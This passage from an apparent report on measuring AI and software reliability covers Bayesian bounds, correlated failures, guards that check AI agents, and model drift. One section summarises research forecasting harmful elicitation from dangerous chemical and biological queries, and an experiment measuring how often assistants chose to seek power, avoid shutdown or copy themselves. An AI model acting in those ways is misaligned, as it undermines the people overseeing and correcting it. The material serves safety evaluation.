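Bayesian methods can combine test results with an assessor's prior opinion of a system, but the answer depends on how the assessor expresses that opinion, even when it is weak. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test driving, compares a flat prior with Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to failure rates near zero. Both are standard choices for someone with no prior knowledge. With Jeffreys' prior, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation falls from 275 million miles to 176 million, without any new evidence about the car.

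In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can justify, rather than a complete prior, and the method finds the worst answer consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out a case where the assessor's only stated belief is 99% confidence that p is at most 0.0005.

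Write y for the claimed limit, 0.0005, and x for the remaining doubt, 0.01. In the worst case, p is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system always fails if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

x + y − xy = 0.0105

This is about one in 95, which is 21 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

Tests help quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. After n clean tests, the worst alternative is a failure probability z that is high enough to do harm but low enough to have escaped notice. The chance of failure on the next demand becomes

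[y(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + (1 − z)^n x]

and the method chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. After only 50 clean tests, the result falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057. But it can never fall below 0.0005, even after a million clean tests, because the assessor has said nothing to rule out a p of exactly 0.0005.

Bishop and colleagues overcome this limit by letting the assessor also state a probability that the system has no faults. The table gives the worst-case results after 1,000 tests without a failure. In every row, the assessor is 99% confident that p is at most 0.0005.

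| Prior belief that the system has no faults | Chance of failure on the next demand |
| --- | --- |
| None stated | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,300 |
| 90% | 1 in 31,000 |

With many more tests, the 2011 formula for a possibly faultless system is not conservative enough. It assumes that if the system has faults but meets the claim, p is exactly 0.0005. After 10,000 clean tests this is optimistic, because such a system would almost certainly have failed by then. A p of about one in 8,000 is more worrying, because a system with that p could easily have passed every test. For an assessor who is 50% sure of no faults, the formula gives a chance of failure of one in 300,000, but the worst case is about one in 36,000. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general method for finding the worst values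 of p. They also note that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so an assessor who changes the claim has to find the worst case again.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to self-driving cars. That paper and a longer study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), found that prior knowledge can help substantially if, before road testing, the design already gives strong grounds to expect safety.

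For example, suppose engineers designed a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor assigns some probability to their success and wants to be 95% sure that the car's death rate is at least lower than that of human drivers. In the worst case, a successful design is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and an unsuccessful one is barely worse than them.

| Prior belief that the design succeeded | Miles needed without a death |
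| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs almost the same test distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated. A more optimistic assessor needs a quarter of that distance, and a more sceptical one needs considerably more.

Here the prior belief replaces about 200 million miles of driving, so it needs its own evidence. Assessors could look at earlier projects in which engineers were 90% confident and count how many met their targets. The road tests are also a partial check. If the car is 100 times safer, the chance of a death in 69 million miles is less than 1%, so a single death should make the assessor doubt the design. Completing those miles without a death is much less informative, because a car no better than human drivers would do so 47% of the time.

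Miles driven in one city are also weaker evidence about reliability in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the common practice of counting either all or none of a vehicle's earlier miles after such a move, and uses conservative Bayesian inference to give them partial weight.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Testers can learn more from a query to a language model than from a driverless car's trip, which either ends in a crash or doesn't. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying on another try. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for each query and call it the query's elicitation probability. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among many more queries.

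The method has four steps.

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as those expected in use.
2. Measure how likely each query is to produce the harmful output, either from token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a line that relates the size of these probabilities to how rare the queries are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

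The fitted line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the forecast is

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are the fitted constants. This means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and that the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. In base 10, −log Q has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Extending the pattern gives the last three rows.

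| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the model answers each query once and the same curve describes all of them, an ordinary test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, while a million queries have about a 74% chance.

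Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made each forecast from a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old.

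The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been even larger. These were at very low probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of the ten worst, did less well and was too low 72% of the time. The new method was too low only 34% of the time, which is better for safety, but those forecasts still made the system look safer than it was.

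In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because this takes little compute. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so they also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for the keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were still good, and were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time. This experiment is closer to real misuse, although an answer can contain the keyword and still be useless.

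The researchers also tested requests that weren't attacks. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and they measured how often each assistant chose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their method's estimates for the worst assistant were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But the assistants only answered multiple-choice questions, and their answers may not match what they would do when free to act.

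The method assumes that the pattern among the ten worst test queries continues among queries too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten queries makes a forecast sensitive to the sample, that the test may be too small to reach the extreme tail, and that their forecasts lack error bars. Their comparisons covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular model may receive billions a day. The method could also miss a weakness unrelated to the failures seen in the test. For example, a model might refuse requests in English but comply with one rare phrase in another language. If no test query uses that phrase, the ten worst queries provide no evidence of the weakness.

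The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Attackers violate this assumption because they change their requests when one fails. The researchers studied only attackers who don't adapt, and left changes in the mix of queries to later work.

A developer can check part of the assumption before release by forecasting from the first 1,000 queries and then running 100,000 more. After release, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability among live queries and updating the forecast. If that probability rises faster than predicted, the developer may still have time to fix the weakness before the model produces the harmful answer. This works only if the developer also measures elicitation probabilities for requests the model refused, because a log of its responses would show no problem until the first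 failure.

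## Dependent failures and systems with several components

The zero-failure bound treats each passed test as independent evidence, but test results are often linked. If an airline's chatbot misreads a booking in its first reply, its later replies to that customer will probably be wrong too, so six failures may provide little more evidence than one. Questions about the same passage can also fail together, as can requests that reach the same faulty server. Zhao adds that conversations with different customers may share search results or a cache.

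Components of a system can also fail together. A second model that checks the first is of little use if both make the same mistakes.

### What 2,000 responses are worth

Suppose a tester collects 2,000 responses from 100 conversations of 20 responses each. Write ρ for the correlation between two responses in the same conversation. It is 0 if a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely, and 1 if all the responses in a conversation succeed or fail together. For N responses in conversations of length m, the effective sample size is

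N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 2,000/4.8, or about 417. If 5% of the responses are failures, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 2,000 independent responses. Doubling the length of each conversation to 40 responses raises the effective sample size only to 455, while doubling the number of conversations raises it to 833.

A tester can also estimate the effect of dependence directly from the results, using the clustered standard errors that Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The tester scores each failure as 1 and each success as 0, subtracts the average score from each, and adds up the differences within each conversation. The standard error is then

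√(sum of the squared conversation totals) / N

If the 100 failures fill five whole conversations, each of those has a total of 19 and each of the other 95 has a total of −1. The standard error is √(5 × 361 + 95)/2,000, or 2.2 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 0.5 points however the failures are distributed. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. When they are three times as large, the data contain only a ninth of the information they seem to. Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters, so they work poorly for a benchmark with 500 questions about five passages.

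Hierarchical models give each conversation its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution that all conversations share. *HiBayES* (2025) applies this approach to AI evaluations. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's Gemini models as tutors, used hierarchical regressions because each participant tried every system several times and each expert rated every system several times.

A hierarchical model can also estimate how failures are distributed across conversations. With an average failure rate of 5%, a correlation of ρ = 0.2 and a beta distribution (a common choice for rates), 68% of 20-response conversations contain no failure, compared with 36% if responses were independent. Correlation makes the tester's estimate less certain, but it also means that fewer customers see a failure.

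### Doubts about independence

These methods work only if there are some failures. If all 2,000 responses are correct, a tester cannot tell whether failures come in clusters. The zero-failure bound would be one failure in about 670 responses if the responses were independent, but one in 140 if they were equivalent to only 417 independent responses. A cautious tester can treat each conversation as a single demand, in which case 100 conversations without a failure show that at most 3% of conversations contain one.

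Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model a series of tests with two numbers: the failure probability x, and the chance λ that one failure follows another. The tests are independent if λ = x. The chance of n clean tests is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

A program that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 independent tests. When the tests are dependent, the chance rises to 22% if λ is 0.5 and to 74% if λ is 0.9. The average failure rate is the same in each case, but when failures come in longer runs, the stretches without failures are also longer.

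Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to allow for doubts about whether tests are independent. In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults and thinks that, if it does have faults, it fails on one demand in 100. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the chance that the program is faulty falls from 10% to about one in 200,000.

Now suppose the assessor allows a 1% chance that the program is faulty and its failures are perfectly correlated, so that the tests either all fail or all pass. Passing every test is almost no evidence against that possibility. The chance that the program is faulty stays at about 1.1%, no matter how many tests it passes.

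Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but an assessor needs a reason to rule it out. Restarting the system between tests and spreading the tests over different days and servers would give one, but running more tests in the same session would not. Salako and Zhao applied their method to a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

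### Two components that fail together

If two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail on the same task is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study models that check the same claims. The table applies the formula to two models that each fail on 5% of tasks.

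| Correlation | Both fail | First model's failures that the second gets right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the models fail together ten times as often as independent ones would, and the second model can expose only about half of the first one's mistakes.

Models can fail on the same tasks without influencing each other, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of tasks are hard, and each of two models independently fails a random half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. Each model then fails on 5% of all tasks, and both fail on 2.5%, so their failures have a correlation of 0.47.

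Correlated failures can raise or lower a system's reliability, depending on how its components are combined. If three agents must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives 86%, but the true rate would be 95% if their failures were perfectly correlated. If the agents are backups for one another and their failures are correlated, multiplying their failure rates makes the system look far more reliable than it is. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their reliabilities gave the wrong answer.

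### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together in only about three runs per trillion.

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, as they report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at one university in Virginia and one in California wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference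 program.

Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The researchers' test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such inputs if the versions had failed independently. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

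The students had not copied from each other, but several made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several faults found in other versions, which weakens the possible objection that students are not professional engineers. The dispute with supporters of N-version programming was sharp enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

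More testing can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter most. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the pair actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

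Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometrical, and it appeared in all three languages and in versions from several agent systems.

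Ron and colleagues still recommend voting because groups of three averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single version. This comparison overstates the benefit, since one version caused 10,469 of the 18,597 failures, and without it the average for a single version is 173. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, but the rest averaged 416 failures. Voting worked well against mistakes that only one member made, but it did nothing when two members shared the common mistake.

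### Shared errors among language models

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

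Shared errors affect models that judge other models. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates weaker models, as Kim and colleagues found. It also marks down better models for correct answers to questions that it gets wrong itself.

Adding judges helps little when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Applying the formula for conversations to this panel gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

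The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. The models are now old. Also, the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed widely on some items, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose models A and B each fail on half of all tasks, independently. If model C fails only on the tasks where exactly one of them fails, and on all of those, the three never fail together. If C instead fails only on the tasks where A and B both fail or both succeed, and on all of those, the three fail together on a quarter of tasks. In both cases, every pair has a correlation of zero.

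Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly and found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted 2.1%. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could get those 17 problems right. However, 17 is a small number, and a wrong answer key would also make every model seem to fail at once.

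Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from another company helped only slightly in avoiding shared errors. They tested classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

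A checker whose failures are less correlated with the model's can still miss more of the model's failures if it fails more often overall. If a model fails on 5% of tasks, the formula for joint failure gives a joint failure rate of 2.6% with a checker that also fails on 5% and has a correlation of 0.5. With a checker that fails on 15% and has a correlation of 0.3, the rate is 3.1%.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. This gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

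Testers may be able to choose better combinations by comparing how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models to measure how much structure the answers shared. Models with less in common gave fewer of the same wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the effect was modest. Groups of five models selected this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

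### When a guard lowers the claim required of the AI

A guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby propose avoids much of this problem because it doesn't repeat the AI's task. An airline's agent must understand a customer's story and the fare rules to decide on a refund. The guard can be a few lines of ordinary code that look up the fare and block any refund larger than that. The rate of harmful actions is then

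chance that the AI proposes one × chance that the guard lets it through

If the airline can accept one oversized refund in a million conversations, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of the oversized refunds the agent proposes, then the agent can propose one in every 1,000 conversations. About 3,000 test conversations in which the agent proposes no oversized refund can support that rate, whereas testing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about three million.

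The second probability must describe how the guard performs on the agent's bad proposals, which may be unusually hard to catch. Collecting 3,000 of those from ordinary use would take about three million conversations, and the guard was supposed to make testing on that scale unnecessary. A guard therefore helps most when it is simple enough that engineers can use their knowledge of its design, as well as test results, as evidence that it is reliable.

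The guard also needs its own source of information. If it takes the fare from the agent's notes instead of the airline's database, a single misreading can make both the agent and the guard fail. Somebody must also be able to write down which actions are unacceptable, and the system must be able to stop safely when one is blocked, as a train can but an aircraft in flight can't.

Even a perfect guard prevents only the harm it is designed to block. The refund guard won't detect that the agent has told a customer the wrong deadline or sent a permitted sum to the wrong person. Stopping a bad action also leaves the customer's request unfinished. Suppose an agent gets 2% of requests wrong, and a broader guard stops 90% of those along with 0.5% of the correct ones. If nobody takes over the stopped requests, the failure rate rises to about 2.5%. If staff take over and handle 95% of them correctly,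 it falls to about 0.3%, making the system much more reliable than the agent alone.

The saving can disappear when the guard relies on AI to perceive the world. Suppose a car's driving system overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does a guard with its own camera and neural network. If their failures were independent, they would both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But both may struggle to detect dark clothing at night. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, they both miss one pedestrian in 2,000, so the guard only halves the risk. Even a correlation of 0.001 would double the one-in-a-million rate, and no practical test could rule out a correlation that small.

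Using different sensors or limiting the car to narrowly defined conditions may reduce the overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest defence in depth, in which a simpler or different system guards the learned guard, and so on down to conventional software. An engineer can't multiply the layers' miss rates to get the overall rate, because each layer has to catch what the earlier ones missed. For the car, the last layer might be a conventional emergency brake. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no obvious equivalent, because checking whether the advice is right requires understanding it, which currently takes another language model.

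## How long reliability evidence stays valid and what a claim must state

Reliability evidence applies to the configuration that was tested. Zhao takes this to include a language model's weights, system prompt, settings, document search, filters, caching and routing. If an airline adds a guard to its agent after testing, its customers are using a different system from the one tested, and much smaller changes can have the same effect. The evidence also depends on who uses the service and how testers judge its answers.

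### What makes evidence expire

The table shows three kinds of change and a way to check for each.

| What changes | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service | The provider updates the model behind the same name | Rerun old requests and judge the new answers as before |
| Its use | A price rise brings in a new kind of billing dispute | Compare recent requests with those in the test |
| The judge | A newer model grades the answers | Have it grade stored answers that the old judge graded |

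Suppose a chatbot's measured failure rate rises from 2% to 3% in the same month that its owner changes the judge. If the new judge also marks 3% of the previous month's stored answers as failures, the chatbot has probably not changed.

Customers often can't see that a provider has changed a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about chance, while GPT-3.5's rose. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse. A firm that had tested either model in March could not have told from its results whether its own failure rate had risen or fallen by June.

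*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5's behaviour in long conversations reversed between August and October 2025. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, and helpful behaviour was about ten times as common as harmful behaviour in October. The researchers tested the model through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The model's name in the API was the same both times, but a provider can point such a name at an updated version, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains. The August results came from an earlier study, so a difference in procedure might have contributed, but GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, which makes that less likely.

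Some answers will differ even if nobody has changed the model. Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions again, and 2.8% of its answers differed in one measurement and 7.0% in another. If 7% of a model's answers change when the same questions are repeated, a 5% difference between two months is not evidence of an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* discusses five earlier studies of changes in models' behaviour and notes that none reports the smallest change it could detect.

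### How three small changes degraded Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to shorten waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
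| 26 March | A bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, instead of once | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

The API was unaffected, so a firm that tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong.

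Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that users had left idle, and when staff tried to reproduce it, an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Many staff were also using a different build from the public one.

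Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, and saw the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. Drops of this size are easy to miss. If a change lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, a tester who runs 500 independent tasks on each version has only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to four in five, the tester needs about 2,900 tasks per version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

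One user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had become more likely to start editing code without researching the problem first. InfoQ (2026) points out that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, although the symptoms match closely.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt and to introduce risky changes gradually. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. Those parts can be hard to identify. For example, the bug accidentally affected the agent's memory, even though it was in a feature meant to save computation.

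### Monitoring and late reports

Monitoring can catch changes that nobody announced or expected. Pan and colleagues suggest watching both requests and results. An unusual mix of requests may mean that users have changed. More abstentions, tool errors or corrections by staff may mean that the service has got worse.

Someone then has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. Suppose an airline's chatbot normally fails in 1% of conversations, an update raises that to 2%, and staff check 200 random conversations a day.

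| Failures in one day that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 19 days | 3 days |
| 6 | 2 months | 5 days |
| 8 | 2.7 years | 20 days |

Pan and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a delay in detecting a change. A sequential test, which combines evidence from several days, usually detects a small but lasting change sooner with the same number of false alarms.

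These delays assume that staff recognise each failure on the day it happens. An airline that relies on complaints will take longer, because a customer who gets the wrong refund deadline may not find out until the airline rejects the claim weeks later. If customers report only half of all failures within a week, a doubling of weekly failures will look normal at first.

Waiting longer doesn't reveal failures that customers never report. If one affected customer in ten complains, and a new feedback button raises that to two in ten, complaints will double even though the chatbot fails no more often. Customers also can't see some failures, such as a summary that leaves out an important charge.

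Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing, so that a company doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment for every release.

### Field records without the amount of use

Outsiders seldom have access to a company's logs, so they often rely on public reports of failures. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did, had 878 incidents by late 2024. Hong and colleagues examined the 126 incidents reported by October 2021 and classed 72 as reliability problems. Zheng and colleagues report that people died or were injured in 29 of those 72. Journalists are far more likely to report an injury than a chatbot's wrong answer, so this 40% share is not a reliable estimate of how often reliability failures hurt people.

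Zheng and colleagues use the incidents to study causes, such as bias, prediction errors and deliberate attacks. They say the data can't show how likely an incident is, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and many incidents may go unreported. A rise in reports could mean that systems have got worse, that more people use them, or that journalists are paying more attention.

A raw count can be misleading. In California's records of self-driving tests, Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox over the two years researchers studied, but only about a seventh as many per mile.

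Zheng and colleagues' DR-AIR repository includes both kinds of record. Its datasets are:

- the cleaned incident reports
- California disengagements, with each car's monthly mileage
- California collisions, which the researchers could link to a company but not to a particular car
- the experiment in which researchers attacked and retrained an image classifier
- 252 runs that tested how two classification algorithms cope when some categories are rarer than others
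- simulated drives in which researchers inserted errors into a car's vision system to see whether they spread

Only the California data include both failures on real roads and the amount of use. The number of trials in the experiments is also known, but the researchers chose how often to attack the classifier or insert an error, so the results don't show how often failures occur in practice. Pan and colleagues add that the repository has no data on language model agents.

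California has mileage figures because it requires companies to report them. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems doesn't state how many sessions each change affected. Anthropic's Economic Index reports give each task's share of use, but calculating a failure rate from 50 reported failures would require the total amount of use. Pan and colleagues want companies to log each failure with the system's version, the failure's severity, and the hours worked or tool calls made.

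### A complete reliability claim

A company can count its own conversations, so it doesn't have this problem. Zhao imagines a company whose language model answers billing questions. The model can read a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies and can refer customers to staff, but it can't change an account. The claim below is based on Zhao's, with invented dates and limit on new kinds of dispute.

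| Part of the claim | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Users | Customers who dispute a bill in the company's support chat |
| Unit | One conversation, from a new dispute until the customer gets an answer, is referred to staff, gives up or reaches a limit on length |
| Failure | Severity 3 or higher: materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
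| Requirement | A 95% upper confidence bound below 2.5% on the failure probability per conversation |
| Version | The model, prompt, settings, policy documents, filters and routing in use on 1 March |
| Limits | Valid until 31 August, or until any part of that version changes or a new kind of dispute exceeds 10% of conversations |

Zhao chose 2.5% only as an illustration. It is a modest target, since a company with 1,000 disputes a day could meet it and still have more than 20 serious failures a day.

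If the conversations are independent and the judge is accurate, the zero-failure bound gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.975) ≈ 118.3

The company therefore needs 119 conversations without a failure. If it decides beforehand to allow one failure, it needs the smallest n for which

0.975^n + n × 0.025 × 0.975^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

which is 188. Allowing two failures takes 250.

The shortest test, which requires 119 conversations without a failure, will often reject a good service. A service that fails in 1% of conversations has only a 30% chance of passing. Its chance rises to 44% if the test instead allows one failure in 188 conversations.

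The company also can't switch tests halfway. If it plans 119 conversations but extends the test to 188 whenever it sees one failure, the chance of accepting a service whose true failure probability is 2.5% rises from 5% to about 7.5%. Similarly, if the company tests ten releases that each have a failure probability of 2.5%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 119-conversation test. According to Zhao, continuous monitoring still needs rules for such repeated decisions.

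In Zhao's example, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. About 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would give those figures. The company should not accept the service on this evidence, because the upper bound is above 2.5% even though the estimate is below it. But the company also hasn't shown that the service is too unreliable. The same failure rate in about 1,400 conversations would bring the upper bound just below 2.5%.

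### The parts that are hard to justify

Checking the assumptions behind this calculation could take months. If the judge misses 20% of serious failures, 119 apparently clean conversations support a bound of 3.1%, and the company needs 149 such conversations to reach 2.5%. To measure how many failures the judge misses, experts have to find many real ones. If 1% of conversations contain a failure, finding 100 would mean reading about 10,000 conversations.

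People also have to agree on what severity 3 means. Reviewers may disagree, for example, about whether a $2 mistake on a bill is materially wrong. Zhao considers it an open research question whether independent assessors can apply such a specification in the same way.

The claim also has a loophole, because a service that refers every customer to staff could meet it without resolving any disputes, much like a program that never answers. I would add a second requirement, such as a limit on the share of conversations that end in a referral.

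The conversations may not be independent if customers return about the same bill. If the 119 conversations are mostly pairs that always succeed or fail together, they provide only about as much evidence as 60 independent conversations, and the bound rises to 4.9%. Sampling one conversation per customer would help, but a billing error that affects thousands of customers would still link the outcomes of their conversations.

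The company can't know what limit to set on the share of new disputes until it has tested some of them. Suppose the service fails on 1% of familiar disputes and 15% of disputes about a new tariff. Its overall failure probability reaches 2.5% when new disputes make up about 11% of all disputes, so a limit of 10% is just low enough. If it failed on half of the new disputes, the limit would have to be about 3%.

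If the company rents the model, it may not be able to keep the version fixed. It can ask the provider for a version that won't change, and regularly rerun a set of old requests to check for changes. A system that updates itself poses a harder problem. Pan and colleagues would give each update a version number and test it independently, but a system that updated every night would then need at least 119 new conversations a day to support this claim.

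### What the EU and NIST ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's guidance requires a quantified reliability claim like this one. The Act's closest provision, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those for biometric identification, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their providers must declare in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and how they measured it. A billing chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

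That declaration will contain a number, but Article 15 sets no minimum and doesn't require a confidence bound, a unit of use or a description of typical users. A provider could apparently declare 97% accuracy on its own test set and nothing more. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so more detailed expectations may follow.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as lifts. It cites delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any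 case. Much smaller changes can make test results out of date, such as the two-sentence instruction that made Claude Code worse.

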